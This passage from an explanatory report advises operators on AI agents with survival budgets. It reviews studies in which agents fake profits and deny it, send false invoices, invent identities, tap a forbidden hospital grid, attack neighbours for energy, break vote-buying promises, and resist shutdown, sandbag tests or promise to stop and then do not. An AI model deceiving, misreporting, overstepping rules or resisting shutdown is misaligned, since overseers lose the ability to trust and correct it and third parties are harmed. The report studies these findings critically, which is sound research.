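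Another weakness of simulated results is that an agent may know it is in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the benchmark's paper. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and finished 12th. The same model made almost all the sales to real customers in MMM-Bench.

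### Agents that had to earn their keep

In *OpenLife* (2026), Masumori, Doi and colleagues released six agents onto the internet with long-term memory, payment tools and a starting balance of $600. The agents had no assigned task beyond keeping themselves running, and the cost of each call to a language model was deducted from their money. Running out meant what the researchers called "operational death", whereas an agent that earns nothing in an ordinary profit contest just gets a bad score.

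None of the agents earned enough to cover its costs. From 9 May 2026, the researchers paid them a basic income of $15 a day to keep them running. On day 85, a stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5, which Masumori and colleagues describe as the first income an agent earned outside any task they had assigned.

Part of the trouble was that an early version woke its agent every five minutes. Dozens of these wake-ups came overnight at a few cents each, so the agent spent most of the day's budget waking up and going back to sleep. The larger obstacle was the market's sign-up checks, phone verification and puzzles designed to exclude bots, which kept agents from working even when they had something to offer.

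One of the agents, writing as samiopenlife, described its results in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. It earned the $50 in its second week by building a bot for a client. After that, one publishing site banned it, another suspended it, a marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids, and it got no work through a second marketplace. The spending figure is only an estimate, since it equals 79 days at a budget of $30 a day. Masumori and colleagues describe a $600 start followed by $15 a day, which would come to roughly $1,100 by then. On either figure, the agent earned less than a twentieth of its costs.

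Masumori and colleagues did not see the agents escalate to harm, seize resources or try to escape their limits, even after removing a default instruction against self-preservation. That is mildly encouraging, but people monitored the agents, could stop any of them and eventually supplied the money the agents failed to earn. One agent also ran a command using credentials from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. An agent that urgently needs income may be an easy target for anyone who offers it a job.

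Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* ran a blunter test. It told two agents to make money "by any means necessary" and warned that they would die if they ran out of tokens. Another language model simulated the internet, so no real person could be harmed. The agent with 10,000 tokens kept reminding itself to stay within the law and earned nothing. The agent with a million tokens also earned nothing, but it invented a name, birth date and address for a job site and applied for a $120 job, claiming experience it didn't have.

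There was only one run of each, and both agents suspected a simulation, so chance could easily explain the difference. The result still counts against a simple view that poverty makes agents dishonest. A larger budget lets an agent try more things, including more dishonest ones, so an operator shouldn't treat a large balance as a safeguard.

### A profit goal an operator can use

Where an operator can list the jobs, paying for verified work avoids most of these problems. Profit makes sense when finding customers is itself the job. Take an invented agent that sells printed programmes for local events. Its operator could set these terms:

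| Term | What the agent may do | How the operator enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Lose up to $400 in total, including computation, and spend up to $40 a day | The payment card and the model account stop working at the limit |
| Forbidden methods | Contact or invoice only people who have written in or placed an order; make no false statements; agree no prices with competitors; buy no users, sales or reviews | The software creates an invoice only from a customer's order and sends email only to people who have made contact |
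| Horizon | Trade for 90 days | The operator calculates profit on day 120, after a 30-day refund period |
| Harm score | Keep serious violations at zero | A reviewer with no share in the profit checks complaints, refund requests and a random sample of messages every week |

The cap has to include computation, or the agent will treat its largest cost as free. A cap on losses works better than a cap on total spending, because it lets a profitable business spend some of its earnings on growth.

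Rules about methods should name the act, not just the tool. Qwen responded to a limit on email by sending invoices instead. A rule against contacting strangers by any means would have covered both. The operator should also explain each rule's purpose and say what to do in doubtful cases. If a delivery deadline is meant to keep promises to customers, the agent can offer a later date before the customer pays, rather than turn the order away as Astra did.

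To choose the horizon, the operator can estimate when the business would pay back its starting costs:

days to break even = days of setup + setup cost / daily profit afterwards

If the agent spends $300 over the first ten days and then makes $10 a day, it breaks even on day 40 and is $500 ahead by day 90. An agent judged after three days would have only losses, so it would do better to stay idle. But a longer horizon gives the agent more time to waste money or annoy people, so the operator should review progress along the way and let the agent close a hopeless business early. The operator could also set aside part of the $400, say $100, for market tests that don't count against profit, provided the advertising company's records show that the tests took place. That would reward an agent for discovering that nobody wants the product, which Astra assumed without testing.

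The harm score should stay separate from profit because deducting harm from profit puts a price on fraud. Suppose the operator deducts $100 for each false invoice. If the invoices average $247, as Qwen's did, sending them is still profitable when more than about 40% of recipients pay. If a false invoice instead cancels the agent's whole profit for the period, no number of paying victims can make up for it. A person can review less serious matters, such as a badly worded advertisement. That person also has to answer the agent's reports, which the management in the Arena did not do.

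Even with a year-long horizon, an agent can raise its final balance in the last week by refusing refunds or taking orders it will never fill. To protect those customers, the operator keeps the refund channel open for the 30 days after trading ends, pays valid claims out of the agent's balance, and counts only what is left as profit.

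## Decide whether agents may trade, lend and assign work

An operator that runs several agents has to decide whether they may give or lend each other energy and who assigns their work. Such a transfer can rescue a useful agent after bad luck. Suppose the accounting agent has 3 units left and needs 9 for the next day's upkeep and work. If it gets 90% of its batches right, it gains a net average of 1.8 units a day, so it could return a loan of 6 units in about four days. If it gets only half right, it loses an average of 3 units a day, and the same loan covers two more days of losses.

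Transfers can also fund specialists. If an agent that can read smudged invoices raises the accounting agent's success rate from 50% to 75%, its help adds an average of 3 units per batch, a quarter of the 12-unit reward. If the accounting agent transfers 2 units per batch to the specialist, both gain as long as the specialist uses less than 2 units of computation. The operator doesn't have to work out in advance who should help whom.

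Transfers make balances harder to interpret. An agent that loses 3 units a day and receives 3 from a neighbour has a steady balance, just like one that earns as much as it uses. Where agents elect someone to assign work, candidates can promise jobs in exchange for votes. Whoever assigns the work can also deny it to a rival without taking anything from the rival's balance.

### Six agents and three tasks a day

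All of this happened in *AI Agent Economics*. Zhang and Shang let agents transfer energy, vote and compete for work, but gave them no strategy to follow. The six agents in each 25-day world were identical and ran on either GPT or DeepSeek models. In symbols, the rule for their daily balance is:

E(new) = max(0, E − c × q − b × a + Σ(x × w × y) + received − given)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
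| E | Balance at the start of the day | 38 on the first day |
| c, q | Energy per call to the language model, and number of calls | c = 0.08 |
| b, a | Daily upkeep, and 1 if the agent owes it that day or 0 if not | b = 3 |
| x, w, y | For each task: 1 if the agent has the assignment, the reward, and 1 if the checker accepts the answer | w = 14, 22 or 34 |
| received, given | Transfers from and to other agents | The agents decide |

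The Σ adds together the products for the day's three tasks. Transfers cancel out across all six agents because every unit one agent receives is a unit another gives, so only checked work brings new energy into the world.

Agents in the 12 main worlds averaged about 23 calls a day, so the average agent spent 3 + 23.2 × 0.08 = 4.86 units a day. Six such agents together needed about 29 units a day, and the three tasks offered 70.

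Yet the agents solved only 62 of a possible 900 tasks and earned 944 units. Only two combinations of 62 rewards add up to 944, and in both, at least 54 of the tasks were the easiest kind. The agents mostly could not solve the harder puzzles, so the energy they could realistically earn was closer to 14 units a day than 70. That is enough for fewer than three agents, so no way of sharing it could have kept all six going. On average, an agent lasted 11 days.

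The agents made 86 transfers totalling 135 units, an average of 1.6 units each, or about a third of a day's spending. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't cover the next day's upkeep, and 30 of the recipients were still active after that charge. But an average agent earned 1.2 units a day and spent 4.86, so most recipients would soon have needed another transfer.

Zhang and Shang also ran one world with no paid work. Its agents sent 83 messages and held elections but made no transfers. The researchers conclude that balances, communication and the ability to transfer energy were not enough to start an exchange without productive work. One world is weak evidence for that, especially as 2 of the 12 worlds with paid work had no transfers either. The agents in the world without work also still had energy left when they stopped at a separate limit on model calls, so perhaps none of them needed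 a transfer.

### What changes when an elected agent assigns the work

In half of the 12 worlds, agents elected an allocator that decided who got each task. In the other half, they held the same elections, but the software assigned tasks at random regardless of who won.

Zhang and Shang compared the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member has everything. For each day, they averaged the Gini coefficient of the agents' task assignments so far with that of their energy balances, then averaged the results over all days. The final average was 0.085 higher in worlds with allocators (0.122 higher for GPT and 0.047 higher for DeepSeek).

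The statistical test behind this result used six worlds from each of two model families, three with allocators and three with figureheads. If the power to assign work made no difference, those labels would be arbitrary. There are 20 ways to choose three worlds out of six, so there are 20 × 20 = 400 ways to relabel both families. Zhang and Shang calculated the difference for all 400. Ten labellings produced a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, which gives a p-value of 10/400, or 0.025. That was the highest value they had decided in advance to accept, so the result only just qualified.

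Nearly all the extra inequality was in energy, whose Gini coefficient rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for task assignments. Agents can therefore receive similar numbers of assignments while some end up with much more energy than others. For example, an allocator could keep the one puzzle that every agent can solve and give others the two that none can. Allocators did assign themselves more work, particularly in the GPT worlds.

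Worlds with allocators also had 2.7 fewer days with unassigned tasks, and the longest time any agent went without a task was 1.5 days shorter. An operator that cares mainly about finished work might accept more inequality in return.

The next table includes four further worlds with allocators, in which energy was only symbolic.

| | Allocators, 6 worlds | Figureheads, 6 worlds | Symbolic energy, 4 worlds |
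|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 52 | 34 | 1 |
| Loans | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Promises of work | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| Promises kept | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Votes exchanged for work | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Longest exclusion, average per world | 4.2 days | 5.7 days | 7.8 days |

Agents promised work in return for votes only where the elected leader had work to assign. In one case, agent A5 offered A4 one of the three tasks and first choice of category in return for its vote for leader. A5 won but gave the tasks to A2, A6 and A1, and later admitted that it had broken its promise.

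Such deals are hard to find by reading messages alone. A text search produced 169 possible promises, but many were only requests or hypotheticals, so Zhang and Shang had to match messages with votes and assignments to find the real ones. They counted a loan only if the borrower sent energy back within a day, so we can't tell from their figures how often borrowers failed to repay.

### When running out no longer matters

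In the symbolic worlds, agents could still see and transfer energy, but an empty balance had no effect on what they could do. All 24 agents stayed active until day 25. They made 1 transfer and no rescues, compared with 41 transfers and 12 rescues in the four matching worlds where energy mattered. Agents still competed for work, with 89 contested elections.

Zhang and Shang interpret this as a shift from helping one another survive to competing for scarce tasks. But nearly all of the fall in transfers came from the GPT worlds, and the whole increase in promises came from the DeepSeek worlds. Agents in the symbolic worlds also lived longer, which gave them more time to make promises. The increase in exclusion is more convincing because it appeared in both model families.

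By contrast, removing the instruction to survive had little effect. All the agents in those four worlds still ran out, and the number of rescues barely changed. An operator that removes the threat of deactivation can expect fewer gifts and loans but still needs fair rules for assigning work.

### Money that stops at the owner

Permission to trade doesn't ensure that energy reaches the agents that do the work. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulated town based on a lakeside district in Nepal and accounted for every rupee. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages.

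They then raised the number of tourists twelvefold. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about 3.1 times as much, so total revenue rose 4.6-fold. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance, so their share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Owners changed the prices of just 0.3% of menu items.

The owners could have passed the money on but rarely tried. In a typical run of about 28,000 tool calls, agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding agents that wages and prices could change would have helped.

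Giving money directly to agents didn't make it circulate either. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each, and 13 simulated days later they still held 96.7% of it. Judging by their purchases, they spent about 4% of the grant, compared with 20% to 50% for human households. A rich agent may therefore save its money instead of hiring specialists. If an agent needs help from others to finish a job, the operator can divide the reward in advance instead of leaving the winner to share it.

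Replacing the Qwen model with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome that Regmi and colleagues compared, and lowered median wealth by 23%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy.

### Giving and taking

*AI Agent Economics* allowed only voluntary transfers. *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, also lets agents steal. Each agent starts with 50 units of energy and loses 1 per turn. It dies when its energy reaches zero or after 100 turns, whichever comes first. An agent can regain energy by finding food. It can also give a nearby agent a chosen amount of energy or take some from it without permission.

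Despite this, theft was uncommon, and agents shared energy in every version. One offered to trade energy for information, promising 5 units to anyone who reported a new source of food. But a theft could start a feud. After one agent took 5 units from another, the victim took energy back and warned of "countermeasures."

Hunger alone does not explain the theft, because groups were most aggressive when food was plentiful, and some agents took energy to drive others out of their territory. The version with plentiful food also gave agents a longer memory, so food supply was not the only difference.

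Agents stole energy most often when they couldn't read the notes that others had left in the world. With readable notes, they could agree on rules and keep shared plans. Despite the theft, populations without readable notes lasted longer, at about 2,250 turns compared with 1,670 in the standard version. Agents also lied in their notes, so open records are more reliable when the software writes them. One agent warned that food was scarce in the south to keep others away.

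### Shared pools

An operator can give its agents one shared pool to draw from instead of separate balances. The agents then don't need to make transfers, but each one gets the full benefit of what it takes, while the whole group is left with less.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this with four copies of the same model sharing an electricity reserve for 24 rounds. The reserve held 60 units when full and renewed itself fastest when half full. In the scarcest version, it gained 9.2 units a round at that level but only 6.9 when a quarter full. Together, the agents needed 11 units a round more than they could supply themselves. They could reduce that need by switching off some equipment, but couldn't communicate.

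All three models tested kept the reserve healthy when their needs didn't exceed its maximum renewal rate, but drew too much when needs were higher. In the scarcest version, early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate, and the reserve fell below half its capacity within five to seven rounds, leaving less energy for the same agents later.

The damage was avoidable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a central planner could have sustained the reserve, and that even four selfish agents could have done so if they gave enough weight to later rounds. The agents acted as though they cared too little about the future, although they were instructed to maintain their own supply for as long as the run lasted.

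A pool of model credits that refills every morning doesn't have this long-term decline, but the agents that start first can still use it up before the others begin. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that limit their use of a shared resource lose out to those that don't, so the shared rules have to enforce the limit. The operator can reserve a minimum number of credits for each agent and let them compete for the rest.

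Letting the agents make the rules is less dependable. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents share a simulated fishery, write laws as short programs and vote on them. In the harshest version, the agents needed 35 fish a round (7 each), but the lake could eventually supply only 28. The group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in only 1 of 40 runs.

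Adding a common reserve of 100 units raised the number of successful runs to 11, and in 10 of those the group kept all five members. Letting the models reason longer also raised it to 11, but all 11 groups survived by expelling members. Letting one agent pass laws on its own resulted in 6 successful runs.

Rehm also found that agents were more willing to expel a member when the ballot didn't name it. Voters approved an expulsion 8% of the time when a preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the same law would remove an agent in a later round. Most voters in the second case understood that the law would expel someone. Where agents vote on who gets work or energy, the operator should require every proposal to name the agents that would lose out.

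### Auctions and equal starting budgets

An auction lets agents compete for a job or resource without anyone assigning it. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents bid virtual money for the right to perform the next step of a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that did the previous step, then receives the winning bid for the step after its own. If an agent pays 10 units for a half-finished task and sells the improved version for 14, it gains 4. An agent that bids more than its contribution is worth eventually goes bankrupt, and the system replaces it. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, agents specialise under these rules without a central controller.

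Prices depend on competition. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) tested chains of translation agents, each buying its input from the one before. When a step had only one possible buyer, that buyer learned to bid almost nothing, and the agents earlier in the chain went bankrupt because they couldn't cover their computing costs. Making the winner pay the second-highest bid didn't help, because a lone bidder then pays nothing and the platform has to subsidise the seller. Adding rival buyers at each step stopped any one buyer from dictating the price. An operator with only one specialist for a step could set a minimum price that covers the seller's computing costs. Operators should also watch for agreements among bidders, since agents in the vending-machine trials fixed prices when they could talk to their rivals.

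Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of virtual currency and bids for shared resources, such as computing time, data or priority in a queue. They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division of resources passes his "envy test" if nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

Equal budgets don't make agents equally good at bargaining, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold real goods for employees in a week-long market. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 people each had $100 to spend, and that those with stronger models got better prices while those with weaker ones didn't realise they were losing out. An operator therefore needs to compare the prices that different agents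 get for similar items rather than wait for complaints.

Equal budgets may not buy equal amounts of work either. At *The Energy Society*'s baseline prices, 900 units pay for fifteen 2,000-token answers from a size-4 model but only ten from a size-9 model. People who have no agent in the auction also can't influence the result, and Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such auctions would need a separate way to account for their preferences.

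### Rules an operator can choose

An operator that owns all the agents can refill a useful one itself, using records the other agents may not have, so it has little need to allow gifts. In *The Energy Society*, gifts made under a group goal kept inefficient agents running. Payments for specific help are more useful, because the buyer often knows better than the operator what that help is worth.

An operator that allows gifts can cap each one at the energy an agent uses in a day, about 5 units in Zhang and Shang's worlds, and block any gift that would leave the donor with less than three days' energy. A second gift to the same agent within a week could trigger a review. For loans, the software can record the amount and due date, and take repayments out of later earnings. No agent should be able to take energy without the owner's consent.

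Records should separate what an agent earned from what others gave it. A useful figure is

balance without help = current balance − energy received + energy given

An agent that holds 20 units after receiving 35 from other agents and giving away 5 would be 10 units in debt without those transfers. The software should also log loans, assignments and the reward for each task, and show them to every agent. It should hide votes from other agents, though, so that a candidate can't check whether it got a vote it paid for. The operator can still log votes privately to look for such deals.

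The operator can rotate jobs among the agents able to do them. An operator who prefers an allocator can rotate that role every few days and bar the holder from assigning tasks to itself. Either way, the rotation should balance the number, value and difficulty of the jobs. It also needs a backup, since the worlds with random assignment had more days with unassigned tasks. For instance, if an agent doesn't accept a job within an hour, the software can offer it to the next one.

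Finally, the operator can reserve some work for agents that have gone longest without any. With six agents and one reserved task a day, no agent waits more than six days, slightly less than the eight days an agent without income would last in Zhang and Shang's worlds. The task has to be one the agent can plausibly solve. A 14-unit reward covers less than three days of spending, so a reserved task gives an agent a chance to recover, but the agent still needs other income to survive.

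If the best agent solves the 14-unit task 80% of the time and the agent next in line solves it 50% of the time, this lowers the group's earnings by 4.2 units on an average day. But it also shows the operator what the other agents can do. An agent that never gets a task has no track record, so the operator can't tell how well it would work.

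## Decide what happens when the balance nears zero

Even with loans and reserved work, some agents will run short of energy. The last few units matter most because they determine whether an agent can continue. An agent that values continuing may then take risks it would otherwise reject.

Suppose an agent owes 5 units of upkeep tonight and has time for one action. A safe job is certain to earn 1 unit. Sending a fake invoice uses 2 units and has a 10% chance of bringing in 15, for an average loss of 0.5 units.

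| Action | Average change in balance | Chance of covering upkeep if it has 40 units | Chance of covering upkeep if it has 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe job | +1 | 100% | 0% |
| Fake invoice | −0.5 | 100% | 10% |

With 40 units, the agent does better with the safe job. With 3 units, the safe job leaves it at 4, one unit short of its upkeep, and it shuts down. The fake invoice gives it a one-in-ten chance of continuing. If shutdown is final, leftover energy is useless, so an agent that places any value on continuing does better with the fraud. The threat of a fine would do little to deter it, because after a failed attempt the agent has only 1 unit left to take.

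The fraud is attractive only because the stop is final, the agent values continuing to run, and no honest job pays enough in time. An operator can change any of these three conditions.

### Attacks when energy runs out

In August 2025, Masumori and Ikegami tested how eight models behave when their energy nears zero. The researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Staying still used 1 unit a turn and moving used 2. An agent could give energy to its neighbour, or kill it and take its energy. The instructions set no goal. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence telling each agent it was a player in a simulation game.

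| Model | Trials with an attack, default / "game" | Trials with sharing, default / "game" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% / 16.7% | 0% / 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% / 50% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% / 0% | 83.3% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% / 0% | 16.7% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% / 0% | 0% / 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

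Five of the eight models never attacked. Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per version. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one in six, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is also uncertain, because the paper's text and table report opposite changes.

Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's drop as a sign that its attacks came from a survival instinct rather than from playing a game, but the extra sentence may just have given the model a different role to play.

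They then told agents to fetch some treasure within 20 steps. In one version the route crossed poison, and the instructions warned that an agent stepping on it would die soon. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied in every trial, and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83.3%. The other four complied in 33.3%. When the route was safe, GPT-4o-mini complied in 50% of trials and every other model complied in all of them.

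A model may stay out of the poison without wanting to survive, because an agent that expects to die before reaching the treasure has no reason to enter, even if it cares only about the treasure. The models also rank differently in the two experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always entered the poison, while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its energy away but usually stayed out. A single survival drive should have produced more consistent results.

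In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) varied how scarce energy was in a simulation. Four copies of a model each had to last 13 turns, used 1 unit of power a turn, and were permanently removed if they reached zero. They could draw on a shared battery or take 10 units from a forbidden grid that, according to their instructions, supplied hospitals and homes. Even in the scarcest version, the battery held enough for all four to last if they shared it fairly.

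Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid an average of 31.3 times per run when power was scarce and 19.7 times when its agents already had enough to survive, so scarcity increased the tapping but did not cause all of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid in any version of the experiment. Five of the 11 models changed their behavior significantly depending on how much power was available.

Moral instructions reduced Qwen's taps on the grid under scarcity to 20.8 per run, although some agents planned to break the rule first and make amends later. Taps fell to 6.9 when the software added a message describing a feeling of guilt to an agent's prompt after it had tapped the grid. Storing a record of each violation in the agent's memory cut them further, to 3.9.

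### The finance agent that faked profits

The experiments in *Survive at All Costs*, from March 2026, are closer to office work. Researchers had four models read a company's accounts and report its profit to the board each year for five years. The researchers threatened each model with dismissal after consecutive losses and told it that nobody would monitor what it did to the raw data. The company made money in the first two years and lost money in the next three.

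| Year | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, profit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2021, profit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2022, loss | 40% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 2023, loss | 40% | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| 2024, loss | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |

Each percentage is the share of a model's five runs in which it reported a false profit, so 80% means four runs. In one run, Gemini reported the 2024 loss as a profit of $261,000. Qwen altered the raw data every time it faked a report. When the researchers later asked about the changes, GLM-4.5 admitted them and the other three models denied them.

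The fraud is real, but the experiment doesn't show that the threat of dismissal caused it, because the same threat applied in all five years. The years differed in whether there was a loss to hide, and an agent might hide a loss simply to please the board. The experiment didn't include a comparison with an agent that had to report the same losses but whose job was secure.

The only remedy the researchers tried was telling the models that unfair work would also lead to dismissal. GLM-4.5 stopped faking reports, but Qwen still faked them in 20% of runs, DeepSeek in 80% and Gemini in 100%. The researchers didn't try removing the original threat instead of adding a second one.

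### A thousand forced choices

The same researchers built a benchmark of 1,000 cases. Each offers a lawful choice that leads to the AI's shutdown and a harmful one that keeps it running. The researchers asked 20 models for a "superficial" thought to show users, a "true inner" thought that nobody else would know, and a choice to go with each.

In their "inner" thoughts, GPT-5-Chat chose harm in 92.7% of cases, Grok-4 in 68.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 2.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did, but it refused to answer in 68% of cases. In the answers meant for users, GPT-5-Chat chose harm 0.9% of the time. The researchers interpret gaps like this as concealment.

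A simpler explanation is that a model that has to write both a public thought and a secret one has good reason to make them different, as a novelist would. The researchers also designed the harmful choices to be almost undetectable and offered no third option, such as asking a person for help. When they asked three small models for a single choice, the share of harmful choices was much lower.

| Model | Harmful "inner" choices | Harmful choices when asked for only one |
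|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.0% | 6.3% |

In another test, the researchers removed the two options and let five models propose their own actions. The models proposed something harmful in 70% to 94% of 50 cases, so the listed options weren't the only cause. But the researchers still asked for separate public and inner thoughts, so the main objection remains.

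They had some success changing a model's internal activity directly. They found a pattern associated with self-preservation in the numbers the model computes, and subtracted it while the model wrote. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful choices fell from 8.8% to 3.1%, and Llama's from 3.7% to 2.5%. Adding the pattern instead raised Qwen's rate to 29.2%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an operator that rents a model from a provider can't normally use it. Very large adjustments made models repeat themselves endlessly.

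### What newer models do

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. In each run, a simulated person gave the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, and the agent had tools to carry it out. The researchers counted any attempt to prevent or delay the outcome as self-preservation, including protests from agents that then complied.

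By that broad definition, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In about 18% of all runs, the agent showed self-preservation and the required step never happened. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61%, but it often handed the decision back to the person, which may be reasonable.

Agents resisted most often, at a rate of 69%, when people asked them to give up access or computing power. The rate for requests to accept shutdown was near the middle of the range. An operator that asks an agent to accept a smaller budget may therefore meet more resistance than one that switches it off.

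Making the consequences less severe helped more than any other change. When agents faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which they blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 5.5's rate fell by 39 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's barely changed.

An agent's promise to stop was poor evidence that it would stop. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent said it would take the required step but never did.

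### Instinct, role or task

There are at least three explanations for this behaviour. Models may have learned a tendency to persist from human writing, as Masumori and Ikegami suggest. They may be playing the threatened machine that the prompt describes. Or they may be pursuing an assigned goal that they can't complete once they are shut down, which would require no survival instinct. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and others that avoiding shutdown is best for most goals when shutdown rules out every other outcome.

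Experiments can help separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. The first two results below come from Zhang and colleagues and the third from Masumori and Ikegami.

| What changed | Explanation under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A high test score led to the agent's deletion instead of having no effect | Learned tendency to persist | Deliberate wrong answers rose from 5% to 24% of runs |
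| Somebody else could reliably do the work | Pursuit of the task | Self-preservation that agents justified by the task fell from 12% to 6% of runs |
| The prompt called the situation a game | Role-play | GPT-4o attacked less, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often |

The test-score result shows that the agent's own fate affects its behavior, but a model playing a self-interested machine would also fail on purpose. A model doesn't have to believe in the threat to play along. In their reasoning, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B identified at least 95% of runs as probable tests, yet they showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of them. Researchers could investigate this by assigning the same models a character that is indifferent to shutdown. If the resistance disappeared, role-play would be the better explanation.

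The evidence for task pursuit is stronger. A coding agent resisted deleting itself and its memory in 10% of runs, but in 54% of runs when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Agents were at least as likely to protect an ordinary software tool from a cost cut as to protect themselves. In *Survive at All Costs*, reminding Qwen3-8B that shutdown would prevent it from fulfilling its mission raised its rate of harmful choices from 8.2% to 46.4%. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), agents seldom broke rules, but making a forbidden shortcut more useful for the task increased violations more than threatening the agent's existence did.

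All three explanations probably apply to some models in some settings. An operator can act without deciding between them, because making the stop less severe and arranging for someone else to finish the work both take little effort.

### The case for hunger and the case against

Some researchers want agents to depend on scarce energy. *AGI Needs Hunger* argues that today's AI systems have no motive of their own because, unlike living things, they don't have to obtain energy to keep going. It says real agency, self-directed learning and even consciousness would require "artificial hunger". *Metabolic Self-Organization* describes an experiment that applies a similar idea to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which uses up a finite energy budget as it writes.

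Others hope that giving agents survival needs will make them kinder. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) proposes that agents with bodily needs could learn to care if they also had a drive to increase their control over the future. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that survival pressure could make cooperation beneficial to agents, because those that served society would receive resources and support. Such agents would adapt as society changed, whereas developers have to keep revising fixed rules.

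These are reasons to study hunger in closed simulations, but they only weakly support imposing it on a working agent. The operator wants finished jobs and doesn't need an agent with motives of its own, and a spending limit already makes an agent economise.

Survival pressure also favours whatever brings in energy, honest or not. Models that obeyed the rules in Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation survived only about half the time, because they managed their power badly and didn't share it. Qwen agents with moral instructions tapped the hospital grid about 21 times per run under scarcity, and all of them survived. An operator who kept only the survivors would have kept the agents that tapped the hospital grid and lost about half of those that obeyed the rules. Masumori and Ikegami's proposal works only if society notices harm and withholds resources in response, which is the problem survival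 pressure was meant to solve.

A drive to control the future also gives the agent a reason to control whether its operator can switch it off. And a low balance doesn't guarantee that an agent will work, as the GPT-5-mini agents that died out in Emergence World showed.

### Continuation as an incentive

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) treats a long-running agent rather like an employee. The agent receives a guaranteed base budget, bonuses for verified work, more authority as its record improves, and some deferred pay if it stays. The prospect of these future rewards gives it a reason to work carefully now.

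Su calculates how much the agent has to value the future for this to work. If careless work pays more today, the next period must count for at least this fraction of the present one:

(payoff from careless work − payoff from careful work) / payoff from careless work

Suppose a verified success earns 10 units. Careful work uses 5 units and succeeds 80% of the time, for an average net gain of 3. Careless work uses 2 units and succeeds 60% of the time, for an average net gain of 4. The threshold is (4 − 3) / 4, or 25%.

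This figure is too low for the rule Su describes, under which the operator permanently stops paying bonuses after any failure it verifies. The formula assumes that careful agents never lose their bonuses, but in this example they fail 20% of the time. If the operator verifies every result and applies the rule to honest failures too, the threshold rises to about 71%. The agent then has to care far more about continuing, which also gives it a stronger reason to resist being stopped.

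Su acknowledges that making continuation valuable to an agent also gives it more to lose from termination. The proposed safeguards include limited authority for new agents, checks that don't rely on the agent's own reports, and a reset that the operator can carry out at any time without negotiation. The base budget also helps, because an agent that fails once still has the means to do its next job. But deferred pay works against these safeguards, because an agent loses that pay when it is reset.

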